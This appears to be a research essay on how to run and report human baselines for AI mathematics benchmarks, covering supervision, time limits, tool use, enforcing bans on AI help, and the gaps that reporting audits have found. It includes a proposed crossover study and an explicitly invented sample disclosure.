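People score slightly higher on ability tests when they are unsupervised. Scherrer and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis of 49 studies in which the average difference was 0.20 standard deviations. That would move someone from the middle of the supervised group to about its 58th percentile. If mathematicians' benchmark scores varied as much as participants' scores did in the study by Collins and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the advantage would be about four points.

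The advantage was larger on tests whose answers people could easily find online. No other factor in the meta-analysis had a significant effect, including how much was at stake. Some of the advantage may come from lower anxiety rather than cheating.

Scherrer and colleagues then ran their own experiment on a long intelligence test that people took at home. Their 226 participants formed three groups:

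| Group | People | How they joined it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by webcam | 74 | Random assignment, after agreeing to be recorded |
| Not recorded | 75 | Random assignment, after agreeing to be recorded |
| Not recorded | 77 | Refused to be recorded |

Supervision had no significant overall effect. The recorded group scored slightly higher on reasoning tasks, but the difference could easily be chance. The videos showed about 4% of the recorded participants cheating, mostly by taking notes or photographing the screen. Everyone earned the same fixed fee, so participants had no financial reason to cheat, and the webcam couldn't show what else was on their screens. The results are therefore weak evidence about a benchmark session with a cash prize.

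The third group, people who refused the webcam, shows why random assignment matters here. They scored significantly lower than those who were recorded on tasks that asked for many original ideas, but they may have been less motivated to begin with. Comparing only these two groups could therefore wrongly suggest that being watched makes people more creative.

Supervised and unsupervised scores can correlate highly even if people score higher without supervision. Chan and Ahn (2023), in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*, found a high correlation among nearly 2,000 students who took both kinds of exam in spring 2020. This is good evidence that the online exams ranked students similarly to the supervised ones. But the correlation would have been just as high if every student had gained ten points on the online exams by looking things up. In a human baseline,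 a ten-point gain could decide whether a model appears to beat people.

### Pay, fatigue and shared rooms

There is less evidence on the remaining session conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests offering financial rewards, but there seems to be no experiment in which mathematicians attempt benchmark problems for different rewards. The SAT studies didn't need to offer rewards because they hid which section didn't count towards students' scores. A benchmark score doesn't help anyone get into university, so organisers have to motivate people with money, interest or competition.

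Fatigue is hard to measure with the number of people a baseline can usually recruit. *A Study of Fatigue Effects from the New SAT* (Liu, Allspach and colleagues, 2004) randomly assigned 97 test-takers to three versions of the SAT, some with an added essay. With about 32 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly half a standard deviation. That is more than twice the average effect of supervision, so a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect of fatigue. The study also tested the effect of one extra essay, while a mathematics session might include six hours on two problems.

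*Setting Doesn't Matter Much* found that it makes little difference whether people are tested in groups or individually. This gives some reason to doubt that a shared room by itself explains much of the difference between the Soohak teams. But when Son and colleagues said that people seemed more engaged together, they were describing teammates who could see one another struggling with a problem, which is different from sitting the same test in silence.

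### From school tests to research problems

School tests are probably a better guide to who benefits from extra time than to how much they benefit. Extra time helps people finish problems they know how to approach, which is presumably why strong students gained most on the SAT. It should also help mathematicians working on problems in their own field.

Extra time could affect benchmark scores very differently from SAT scores because many benchmark sessions leave far more work unfinished. The best Soohak team never attempted 41 of its 79 problems. If more time had let it solve a quarter of those, it would have gained about ten problems, or 13 percentage points, which is four times the average gain on the SAT. On the hardest FrontierMath problems, however, an extra hour might add nothing, even if an extra month would help.

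Standardised tests and AI mathematics benchmarks differ in their participants as well as their problems. Students practise for tests with tight time limits, and test organisations can experiment on very large numbers of them. Wild and Durso (1979), in *Effect of Increased Test-Taking Time on Test Scores*, compared 20- and 30-minute sections of the GRE at about 550 test centres. A benchmark project could not recruit mathematicians on that scale, so it has to get more information from each participant.

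### A crossover study for mathematics

A feasible study could test two conditions at once: one hour or three hours per problem, and pen and paper alone or with non-AI tools. It would need 24 mathematicians and 24 problems, eight of each in every one of three fields. Everyone would work alone on the eight problems in their own field, two per day for four days. Organisers would draw lots to decide who follows which schedule:

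| People in one field | Day 1: problems 1 and 2 | Day 2: problems 3 and 4 | Day 3: problems 5 and 6 | Day 4: problems 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 1 hour, no tools | 1 hour, tools | 3 hours, tools | 3 hours, no tools |
| Two people | 1 hour, tools | 3 hours, no tools | 1 hour, no tools | 3 hours, tools |
| Two people | 3 hours, no tools | 3 hours, tools | 1 hour, tools | 1 hour, no tools |
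| Two people | 3 hours, tools | 1 hour, no tools | 3 hours, no tools | 1 hour, tools |

Each person works under every combination, and two people attempt each problem under each combination. Every combination occurs equally often on each day, so practice and tiredness don't favour any one combination. Since all eight people in a field get the same problems on the same day, nobody can pass answers to someone who will see those problems later. Anyone who finishes early would have to stay apart from those still working.

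The study would produce 24 × 8 = 192 attempts and take each person up to 2 × (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 16 hours. At the Soohak rate of about $76 an hour, the fees would come to roughly $29,000, a quarter of the cost of timing four mathematicians on each of 50 problems for up to eight hours. Finding enough specialists is realistic. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started their task.

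The results from Collins and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how precise the study would be. In a balanced crossover with N attempts, the standard error of an effect is

2s ÷ √N

where s is the chance variation that remains after accounting for differences between people and between problems. Their standard error was about 10 percentage points with 42 attempts, so s is about 33 points. With 192 attempts, the standard error for either time or tools would be 2 × 33 ÷ √192 ≈ 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. The study would detect a true effect of 13 points about four times in five.

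Putting 12 people in each of two separate groups would be much less efficient. Differences in ability between people, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would no longer cancel out, and the standard error would be

√[2 × (20² + 33² ÷ 8) ÷ 12] ≈ 9.5 points

Matching the crossover's precision would then take about 95 mathematicians instead of 24.

The crossover would measure less precisely whether tools help more when people have more time. The standard error for that question is twice as large, about 9.5 points, so the study would not detect a difference as small as the one in the picture experiment. All these figures also assume that each condition helps by about the same amount for every person and every problem. The calculator results suggest that tools may help a lot on a few problems and hardly at all on the rest. If so, the average effect would be much less certain for problems outside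 the study.

Organisers should first test the problems on a few other mathematicians and leave out any that everyone or no one is likely to solve, since those can't show an effect on accuracy. Because of this selection, the average score wouldn't be a suitable baseline for the whole benchmark. Supervision, the room and pay should stay the same throughout. A study of this size would be too small to detect a four-point effect of supervision anyway. Anyone who finishes early should still get the full fee, and each correct answer should earn the same bonus.

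Organisers could also compare the share of problems solved in the one-hour attempts with the share solved in the first hour of the three-hour attempts. If the two were close, a later baseline could run only three-hour sessions and use the results from the first hour as the one-hour score.

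## Banning AI help and checking that the ban holds

A comparison of pen and paper with non-AI tools tells us little if some participants quietly ask a chatbot. The same goes for any baseline of unaided human ability. If a share c of the answers comes from a model that scores a, and people would score h on their own, the measured human score is

(1 − c) × h + c × a = h + c × (a − h)

Undetected AI use inflates a human baseline more when the model's lead over people is larger. The FrontierMath teams averaged 19% in 2025, when o4-mini-medium scored 22% on the same problems. If a tenth of the teams' answers had come from that model, their average would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. With a model that scores 87%, as Claude Fable 5 did on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, the same amount of cheating would add almost 7 points.

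Combined coverage is even easier to distort. Gemini-3-Pro solved 48 of the 79 problems in the Soohak sessions, and the five teams together solved 40. If one team had secretly submitted Gemini's answers, the combined total would have been at least 48, and the model could not have beaten it. There is no evidence that any team did this.

Covert AI use normally raises human scores, so it can hide the fact that a model outperforms people, though it is unlikely to make a model appear to outperform them when it doesn't. It also shortens solving times, which makes problems seem to take less time than they would without AI.

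### Where non-AI tools end

The same product can be an AI tool or a non-AI tool depending on its settings. Search engines often put an AI-written answer above the links, so a participant who looks up a definition may get part of a solution without asking for it. Code editors suggest anything from the end of a variable name to a whole function. Some computer algebra systems include a chat assistant that turns a plain-English description into a calculation.

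A workable rule would ban any feature that uses a language model to write text, code or mathematics in response to the participant's work. It would allow factoring a polynomial or searching by keyword, but not AI summaries or AI-generated code. Some tools are harder to classify, such as a search engine that uses AI to find theorems by meaning. It writes nothing itself but might supply the one lemma that a problem needs. Organisers should therefore also give participants a list of approved programs and settings.

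No rule can keep AI-assisted work out of the reference material. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged AI use, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. The true share of AI-assisted papers may be higher. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports a study in which only one in 40 scientific papers with suspected use of AI writing tools disclosed it. A ban can sensibly cover only the help a participant gets from AI during the session, not AI use in the papers they read.

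### What the rules said

The most detailed instructions come from *ABC-Bench*, a benchmark of biology tasks, in which Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) told participants not to use AI unless a task explicitly allowed it. Participants also had to state whether they had used AI, which sources they had consulted and how long they had worked.

| Event | Allowed | Banned | Reported checks |
|---|---|---|---|
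| FrontierMath competition | Internet search, code in any language | Generative AI tools, contact with people outside the team | None, though the teams met in person |
| Soohak sessions | Any non-AI tools, including internet search | Language models, with a request to avoid AI-assisted search features | None |
| ABC-Bench | Non-AI internet resources | AI such as ChatGPT or Claude | A question about AI use, screenshots for some participants, comparison with models' answers |
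| International Mathematical Olympiad | Writing and drawing instruments | Everything else | Supervised exam |

Epoch AI's wording for the FrontierMath competition doesn't mention AI answers in search results, and a participant could reasonably think that an ordinary search engine isn't a generative AI tool. Son and colleagues addressed this in the Soohak sessions, but only with a request. A request is realistic, since nobody can undo seeing an AI summary at the top of the page, but it doesn't settle how to treat an answer that came from one.

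The olympiad lists what contestants may bring, so nobody has to define AI. This is the easiest rule to enforce, but it excludes the software that mathematicians normally use.

Son and colleagues describe more checks on the people who wrote Soohak's problems than on those who tried to solve them. They invited the five most prolific contributors, all students, to their office to confirm that the questions weren't AI-generated. They also banned several contributors for trying to submit questions written by language models. These contributors could earn money from accepted questions, so their behaviour may not be typical of people paid a fixed fee. Still, it shows that people interested in mathematics won't necessarily follow a rule against using AI.

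### Ways to check, and what they miss

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Almost nothing | Anyone who ignores the rule |
| Signed declaration | A few minutes per person | Anyone willing to lie |
| Screen recording | Privacy, and many hours of review | A phone or second computer |
| Supervised room | Venue, travel and staff | A browser tab that the supervisor doesn't see |
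| Locked machine | Preparing computers and approved software | A phone, unless someone is watching |

An experiment from 2023 shows why trust and declarations are weak. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, asked 720 people on Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for paid studies, to summarise medical abstracts. They told some of them directly not to use AI and estimated its use in three ways. These are the results for people who faced no technical obstacles:

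| Measure of AI use | No request | Direct request not to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| A program trained to recognise AI-written summaries | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Clear signs, such as text copied from ChatGPT's web page | 10.9% | 7.1% |
| Participants' own admissions | 15.8% | 3.0% |

Admissions of AI use fell by four fifths, while the other two measures fell by less than four points, drops that could easily be chance. The request may have persuaded more people to hide their AI use than to stop. In its advice to researchers, Prolific cites the fall from 10.9% to 7.1% as evidence that clear instructions with reasons reduce AI use. The program's estimates from the same experiment suggest a much smaller proportional drop. When Veselovsky and colleagues made the request and also disabled copy and paste or showed the abstract as an image, the program's estimate fell to about 16%.

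A request looked more effective in a later study, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). In a short survey about drones, they flagged 4 of 50 Prolific participants who had received no instructions about AI, but none of the 50 they had asked to avoid it. If the request made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. All 150 of their Prolific participants denied using AI, including five whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise, even though Xu and Malkin had promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. Asking for a declaration is still worthwhile, because it gives honest people a chance to report an AI summary they saw by accident.

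Survey researchers can catch some of the others by logging what people paste and how often they leave the page. These checks work poorly for mathematics because the answer to a benchmark problem is often a single number, which anyone can read off a phone and type in. Participants who are allowed to search the internet also have good reason to switch tabs, and Prolific warns of false flags when a task requires such behaviour. Trick questions could also wrongly flag mathematicians, who may choose the same precise words as an AI. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, suspected AI users mostly called it a sphere or spherical, while most other people said "round" or "circle".

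Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues also compared participants' submissions with answers from AI models. This makes sense for computer code, which two people rarely write the same way, but correct numerical answers will match whether or not a participant used AI. A shared wrong answer is more suspicious, though it may also mean that the answer key is wrong, a possibility organisers should take seriously after the FrontierMath audit.

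For stronger evidence, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues asked freelancers hired through Upwork to turn on the site's time tracker with screen capture, to confirm how long they worked and that they weren't using AI. The same method could work for mathematicians at home, but someone has to look at the recordings. The crossover study proposed above would produce up to 24 × 16 = 384 hours of video. Watching a random tenth would take about 38 hours and could still miss someone using AI on a phone.

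The most convincing option is a supervised room with the organisers' own computers and no phones. The computers would have a programming language, a computer algebra system and access to approved reference sites. Disconnecting participants' own laptops from the internet wouldn't be enough, because some open-weight models run offline. Participants would lose their usual set-up, so they would need time to practise on the computers provided and perhaps to load their own programs beforehand.

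This is practical for a session of four hours or even four days, but not for a problem that someone thinks about for a month, at home and on the train. A very long baseline has to rely largely on trust, so giving people more time makes it harder to know that they worked alone.

### How often people use AI anyway

An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another platform for small paid tasks, used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries they wrote. The instructions didn't forbid AI, so the estimate shows how tempting it was, not how many workers broke a rule.

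Later estimates vary enormously:

- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined three studies from mid-2025 with 928 Prolific participants. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% gave answers consistent with AI use or other outside help, despite measures to deter it.
- Without any request to avoid AI, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.
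- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found probable non-human text in fewer than 1% of responses from 12 survey companies, but flagged about 16% at a thirteenth. Prolific funded the study and created the detector.

The best evidence comes from people's chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of their submissions. Many of these workers also used other AI services, which the histories don't cover.

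That 1% is only partly reassuring for a small baseline, because 21 workers, or 5%, accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. If one mathematician in 20 were a habitual user of this kind, a study with 25 participants would have a 1 − 0.95^25 ≈ 72% chance of including at least one. Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and benchmark sessions are usually both. They identified 60 assisted submissions where the instructions clearly banned AI and a payment decision was available, and the researchers running those studies had paid for all 60.

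The people flagged in the 928-person analysis outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a group gains that much, the group's average rises by 0.09 × 1.5 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations. For mathematicians whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the increase would be almost 3 percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, where current models do far better than most people, the gain per cheater could be much larger.

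None of these studies observed mathematicians in a benchmark session, and the evidence from mathematics is mostly anecdotal. In November 2024, the organisers of the Alibaba Global Mathematics Competition announced that a teacher had helped a student in that year's online preliminary round, which broke a rule against discussing the problems with others. Organisers who can't rule out that kind of help also can't rule out help from a chatbot.

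Project Euler's solvers are unsupervised, so some of them may also have used AI. Holmes and Schmitt think this is most likely on the more recent of their 50 problems, but nobody has measured it. Their method is particularly sensitive to AI use because it selects the five fastest solvers, who may well include AI users. If five people each take 20 minutes, their geometric mean is 20 minutes. If one of them instead uses AI and finishes in two minutes, the mean falls to 20 × 0.1^(1/5) ≈ 12.6 minutes. The problem then looks more than a third shorter, and a model gets less credit for solving it.

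### Who still agrees to work without AI

A perfectly enforced ban can still distort a baseline if it changes who takes part. METR (2026) had this problem in a study of software developers. It had found that AI made experienced developers about 19% slower in early 2025, and it began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for.

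More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had banned AI.

With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but the uncertainty intervals for both estimates included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have contributed to the refusals.

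A mathematics baseline avoids part of this problem. The organisers choose the problems, so participants can't withhold the ones they would rather solve with AI. Giving up AI for an afternoon is also a much smaller sacrifice for participants than giving it up for half of their work. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay as possible remedies.

Refusals could still bias the baseline, and we don't know in which direction. Suppose 30% of the invited mathematicians decline, and they would have scored 10 points higher than those who accept. The baseline is then 0.30 × 10 = 3 points too low for the invited group. If those who decline are instead heavy AI users who are out of practice at working alone, the baseline is too high. A short questionnaire about AI habits, sent to everyone invited, would at least show whether those who decline use AI differently from those who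 accept.

The rapid rise in preprints that acknowledge AI use suggests that organisers who want an unaided baseline from people with ordinary working habits should collect it soon. The rise doesn't mean that these preprints' authors would refuse to work without AI.

### A second baseline of people with AI

Organisers could also measure what similar people achieve with AI. This second baseline would be closer to the way many mathematicians are starting to work, and it would include people who refuse to work without AI. It would also show whether a person using the model still does better than the model alone, which an unaided baseline can't show.

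Suppose people working alone solve 35% of a set of problems and a model working alone solves 60%. If people using the model solve 70%, their involvement seems to add ten percentage points. If they solve 52%, they are probably overruling some of its correct answers. For a fair comparison, the model should get as many attempts alone as the participants give it. Otherwise the ten-point gain might come from asking the model several times rather than from the participants' mathematical insight.

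Some existing baselines, such as those for AppSci-Bench and RE-Bench (METR's set of machine-learning research problems), include AI help but have no unaided group for comparison. A model that matches the average RE-Bench participant has therefore matched a person with the AI tools of the time. If the tools helped, that is a harder target than the same person alone, but these results don't show how much harder.

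The 30-point gain in the study by Collins and colleagues suggests that the difference can be large. Organisers could use the same crossover design to collect both baselines from the same people.

An AI-assisted baseline becomes outdated quickly. A score from people using GPT-5 is weak evidence of what they could do with GPT-6 Astra, whereas an unaided score should remain useful for longer. An AI-assisted baseline is also nearly pointless on a benchmark that the model can almost complete alone. GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, so a mathematician using it could add at most two percentage points. The Erdős problems leave far more room. The same model solved only two of the 68, and a mathematician who noticed a promising idea in one of its failed attempts might get further.

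## What baseline reports disclose and leave out

Readers can judge whether organisers enforced a ban on AI or gave participants enough time only if the published report includes those details. Several research groups have audited such reports with checklists and found that authors leave out a great deal.

### What the audits found

Kang and colleagues examined 101 papers introducing benchmarks with questions about pictures, all from one testing toolkit. They used a language model to help find the relevant passages and checked every entry by hand. Of the papers, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one gave a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

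Of the 47 published human scores, 40 were above 70%, and authors often used the scores to argue that the benchmark was worth having. The paper that introduced V\* was the one that gave the screen resolution, but Kang and colleagues still couldn't reproduce the benchmark's human score, so disclosing one condition evidently isn't enough to reconstruct a session.

A larger audit concerns people who grade text written by models, rather than people who solve problems. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences and checked each against 20 criteria. These are the main results:

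| Detail | Share of papers that give it |
|---|---|
| What the graders judged, such as accuracy or coherence | 98% |
| Number of texts graded | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Anything about the graders' background | 71% |
| Instructions to the graders | 52% |
| Agreement between graders | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 18% |
| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
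| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| A calculation of how large a sample the study needed | 0% |

More than half of the papers met seven or fewer of the 20 criteria, and none met them all. Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet about 15 or 16, since not every criterion applies to every study.

These rates don't transfer directly to mathematics baselines. For instance, agreement between graders matters much less when a program can check the answer. But reporting may be even less thorough when people solve problems than when they grade text. In the picture benchmarks, 28 of the 47 papers with a human score (60%) left out the number of participants, compared with 23% of the papers on graded text that left out the number of graders.

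Reports can disclose just as little about the models. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents disclosed what it cost to run the models. Without that figure, nobody can compare humans and models at equal cost, even if the human baseline is well documented.

### What a missing detail can show

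A paper that reports no time limit may describe a session that had one. Kang and colleagues make this point about their own audit, which they call evidence of a gap in documentation, not of poorly controlled studies. An audit will give a careful team and a careless one the same rating if both report only that "human experts scored 90%".

Audits can also be wrong. Mei and colleagues gave papers credit for any information at all, so the real gaps are probably larger than those in their table. But a fifth of the papers put the details of their human evaluation only in an appendix, where a hurried auditor could miss them.

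Random errors make rare details look more common than they are. If a share r of papers contains a detail, and an auditor finds it in a share s of those papers but wrongly credits a share f of the others, the audit will record

r × s + (1 − r) × f

Suppose 5% of papers contain a detail, and an auditor finds it in 90% of those papers but also wrongly records it in 10% of the rest. The recorded rate is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, almost three times the true rate.

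Errors of this size are realistic. In a test of five papers, the other auditors agreed with the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions. Mei and colleagues also tried a language model as an auditor. It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, about whether a paper included the graders' instructions. It was right 100% of the time about sample-size calculations, but no paper in the hand-checked set had one, so always answering "no" would have done as well.

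Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, took more precautions when they audited reports by three AI companies. For most of the evaluations, two of the researchers rated the text independently, and then all three discussed the ratings. They also invited the companies to object. Contacting authors may also reveal conditions that they recorded but never published.

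A report can also include a detail but get it wrong. Mei and colleagues offer a sample paragraph, based on their own study, to show how briefly authors can report the essentials. The sample gives the agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, but their methods section gives 81%, perhaps because the sample is left over from an earlier draft. An audit that checks only whether authors gave a figure would accept either number.

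### STREAM's items for human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has three items on human baselines. Each has a minimum level and a level for full credit:

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Sample and recruitment | Number of participants and their qualifications, including the fields of any experts | How organisers recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample, such as taking every expert from one research group |
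| Results and differences from the AI test | A suitable summary, such as the mean score | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the two tests |
| How organisers elicited people's best performance | Time allowed and resources available | How they motivated people, how long a typical question actually took, and any problems during the test, such as low effort or broken rules |

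All of this has to appear in the report on the AI model, even if somebody else collected the baseline years earlier. The rule is sensible because researchers often copy a human score from an earlier paper without the conditions of the test. Authors who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

The standard includes sample texts for an invented study. One reports, in a sentence each, that 14 of 15 participants rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher and that someone with technical trouble got an extra hour.

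Full credit depends only on the reporting, so organisers could earn it for a chaotic session if they described it accurately. The items also need additions for mathematics, because none of them specifically covers how a team divided its work or which participants shared a room.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to company reports from the spring before it was published, so they measured existing practice rather than compliance. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for a virology test, although OpenAI and Anthropic both included them for versions of the same test. Google could have improved its reporting just by looking up a published number.

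Some researchers already report much of this. The human baseline in *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, consisted of 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. The paper's appendix gives the $70 payment, the expected maximum of five hours and the permitted aids, which included calculators and translation software. It also reproduces the instructions, which banned AI and search engines and recommended a break every 60 to 90 minutes. A reader would still want to know how long people worked and whether they took the breaks, which the instructions don't show.

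International guidance contains little on human baselines. *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, recommends validated, "statistically robust" baselines where evaluators want to compare AI with an alternative such as human performance. It has no items on participants, time or tools, partly because it covers running existing automated tests and excludes building new ones and interpreting the results. The draft it builds on, which the US standards agency NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), does have a section on analysing and reporting results.

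The guide advises evaluators who adjust how they test a model to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The same advice would work well for human sessions.

### FrontierMath and Soohak on one list

The table below applies ten items, adapted from the standard, to the two mathematics team studies. "Stated" means someone repeating the study could copy the condition, and "partly stated" means they would have to guess some of it. The ratings are based only on the text of each report, not on the results spreadsheet that Epoch AI links to.

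| Item | FrontierMath competition | Soohak sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Number and qualifications of participants | Partly stated: "around forty" people, with examples of what made them eligible | Stated: 25 people, with credentials by team |
| Recruitment | Partly stated: eligibility and a mostly local sample | Absent, except that organisers invited people |
| Time allowed | Stated | Stated |
| Time actually worked | Partly stated: a survey average for people's favourite problem | Absent |
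| Tools and rules on AI | Stated | Stated |
| Pay and prizes | Partly stated: unclear whether prizes were per team or per person | Stated |
| Room, supervision and breaks | Partly stated: the venue only | Partly stated: both shared and isolated settings, but not who worked in which |
| Score of each team | Partly stated: the average and the general range | Partly stated: exact counts for two teams and a chart of all five |
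| Uncertainty in the human score | Absent, apart from a remark about sample size | Absent |
| Differences from the AI test | Partly stated: time and number of attempts, but not the model's tools | Partly stated: time limits versus token budgets, but not the models' tools |

The report by Son and colleagues has four "stated" ratings and three "absent" ratings, while Epoch AI's has two "stated" and one "absent". Small disagreements over ratings would change these totals. For example, another reader could reasonably rate "around forty" as "stated".

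The totals also count every item equally, although an item's importance depends on what the paper claims. Son and colleagues draw a conclusion from differences between teams, so it matters a great deal which team worked in which room. Epoch AI mainly compares the average team with a model, and its teams all competed at the same event, so differences between rooms matter much less to its conclusion.

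A checklist can also miss good reporting. Epoch AI explained at length why its "human baseline" could be 19%, 30%, 35% or 52%, depending on how one counts. None of the ten checklist items covers this explanation, though it probably prevents more misreading than an exact headcount would.

### Why honest reporting is hard

Son and colleagues kept their problems private so that models couldn't train on them, but this also stops readers from checking whether the problems suited one team. They did publish two examples from the wider collection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends publishing an example and letting an independent organisation inspect any details that must stay secret and vouch for them in the report. Organisers could also publish each problem's subject and difficulty, and which teams solved it, without revealing the question. Keeping the problems secret doesn't justify leaving out how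 long people worked.

Other details are missing because nobody wrote them down at the time. Organisers are usually busy when a session starts late or someone leaves early, and they may not write the paper until months later, when they already know the scores. They may well remember an interruption that hurt the team they expected to win and forget one that hurt another team.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) describes a datasheet for human evaluations that researchers can mostly fill in before the study. Its questions include the conditions and how freely people can choose when and how fast to work. Organisers of a mathematics baseline could write the plan in one column beforehand and what happened in another during each session, so that any differences would be on record before anyone marked the answers.

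Candid notes about participants can expose individuals when a team is small. Olympiad results are public, so a determined reader could probably identify some of the medallists on Soohak's Team C. A note such as "One member of Team C lost interest after three hours" would then describe one of a few recognisable people. Son and colleagues decided that their sessions didn't need ethics review, partly because they collected no private data about behaviour. A published log of who left early would come closer to such data.

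Organisers can reduce this risk by describing credentials more broadly, or by reporting interruptions per session when each session includes several teams. Both options make it harder to see how background and conditions affected the scores. Organisers could preserve some of this detail by asking participants before the session what the report may include.

Disclosing more can also make a study look worse than comparable studies. Son and colleagues reported that conditions varied among their five teams, and critics can now use this against them. If they had left it out, many readers would have assumed that the conditions were the same.

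Even a carefully worded caveat can get lost when someone copies a chart without its caption. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding human scores to show how useful human baselines are. On the virology test, however, people had to select every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. The caption explains this, but without it the two scores look comparable. The format matters a lot. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% when it had to pick one answer and 44% when it had to find them all, though the questions also differed slightly.

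A single label can also hide differences in how the human data were collected. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traced the human scores in SuperGLUE, an older collection of ten language tasks. Average pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. For some tasks, only workers who scored at or above the median in training could take the main test, which probably raised the human score.

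Chart makers could put the most important conditions in the label. For the FrontierMath competition, "average of eight teams, 4.5 hours, 23 problems" takes little more room than "human baseline".

### A disclosure for sessions that differed

The following paragraph reports an invented study in which two of three sessions didn't go to plan. It covers all ten items in the table above and gives results by session instead of by team.

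> We recruited 24 mathematicians through mailing lists at three universities. All had or were working towards a PhD in number theory or combinatorics. We planned three supervised sessions on the same afternoon, one at each university, with eight people in each. Participants were to work alone on the same 20 problems for four hours, plus a 15-minute break. They could use computer algebra and web search but not generative AI. Everyone received $300, plus $20 per correct answer. Session 1 went as planned. Session 2 started 25 minutes late and had to end on time, so participants worked for 215 minutes. A burst pipe forced us to move Session 3 online, where we recorded screens but couldn't see phones. Two people left that session after 150 minutes, which reduced its average working time to 218 minutes. We logged these changes on the day and decided before marking to include all 24 people. Participants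 solved an average of 30% of the problems in Session 1, 25% in Session 2 and 42.5% in Session 3. The overall average was 32.5% (95% interval: 19% to 46%, from resampling both people and problems), or 27.5% without Session 3. The model had one attempt per problem, with Python but no web search, and solved 55%. On these problems, it did better than the average participant in every session, though one person solved 60%. Because the sessions differed in several ways, we draw no conclusions from the differences in their scores. We also don't claim that the model would beat specialists who had more time.

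Session 3 has the highest score even though two people left early. Some participants may have used AI on their phones, but they may also have been stronger mathematicians or have worked better at home. A reader who doesn't trust unsupervised sessions can use 27.5% instead of the overall 32.5%. Readers couldn't have made that adjustment if the paper had given only the overall score and said that conditions varied.

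The paper can claim that the model beat the average participant in every session because the model's lead was large. If the model had scored 30%, it would have beaten the average participant in Session 2, tied in Session 1 and lost in Session 3, and the paper would have had to report that the result depended on the session.
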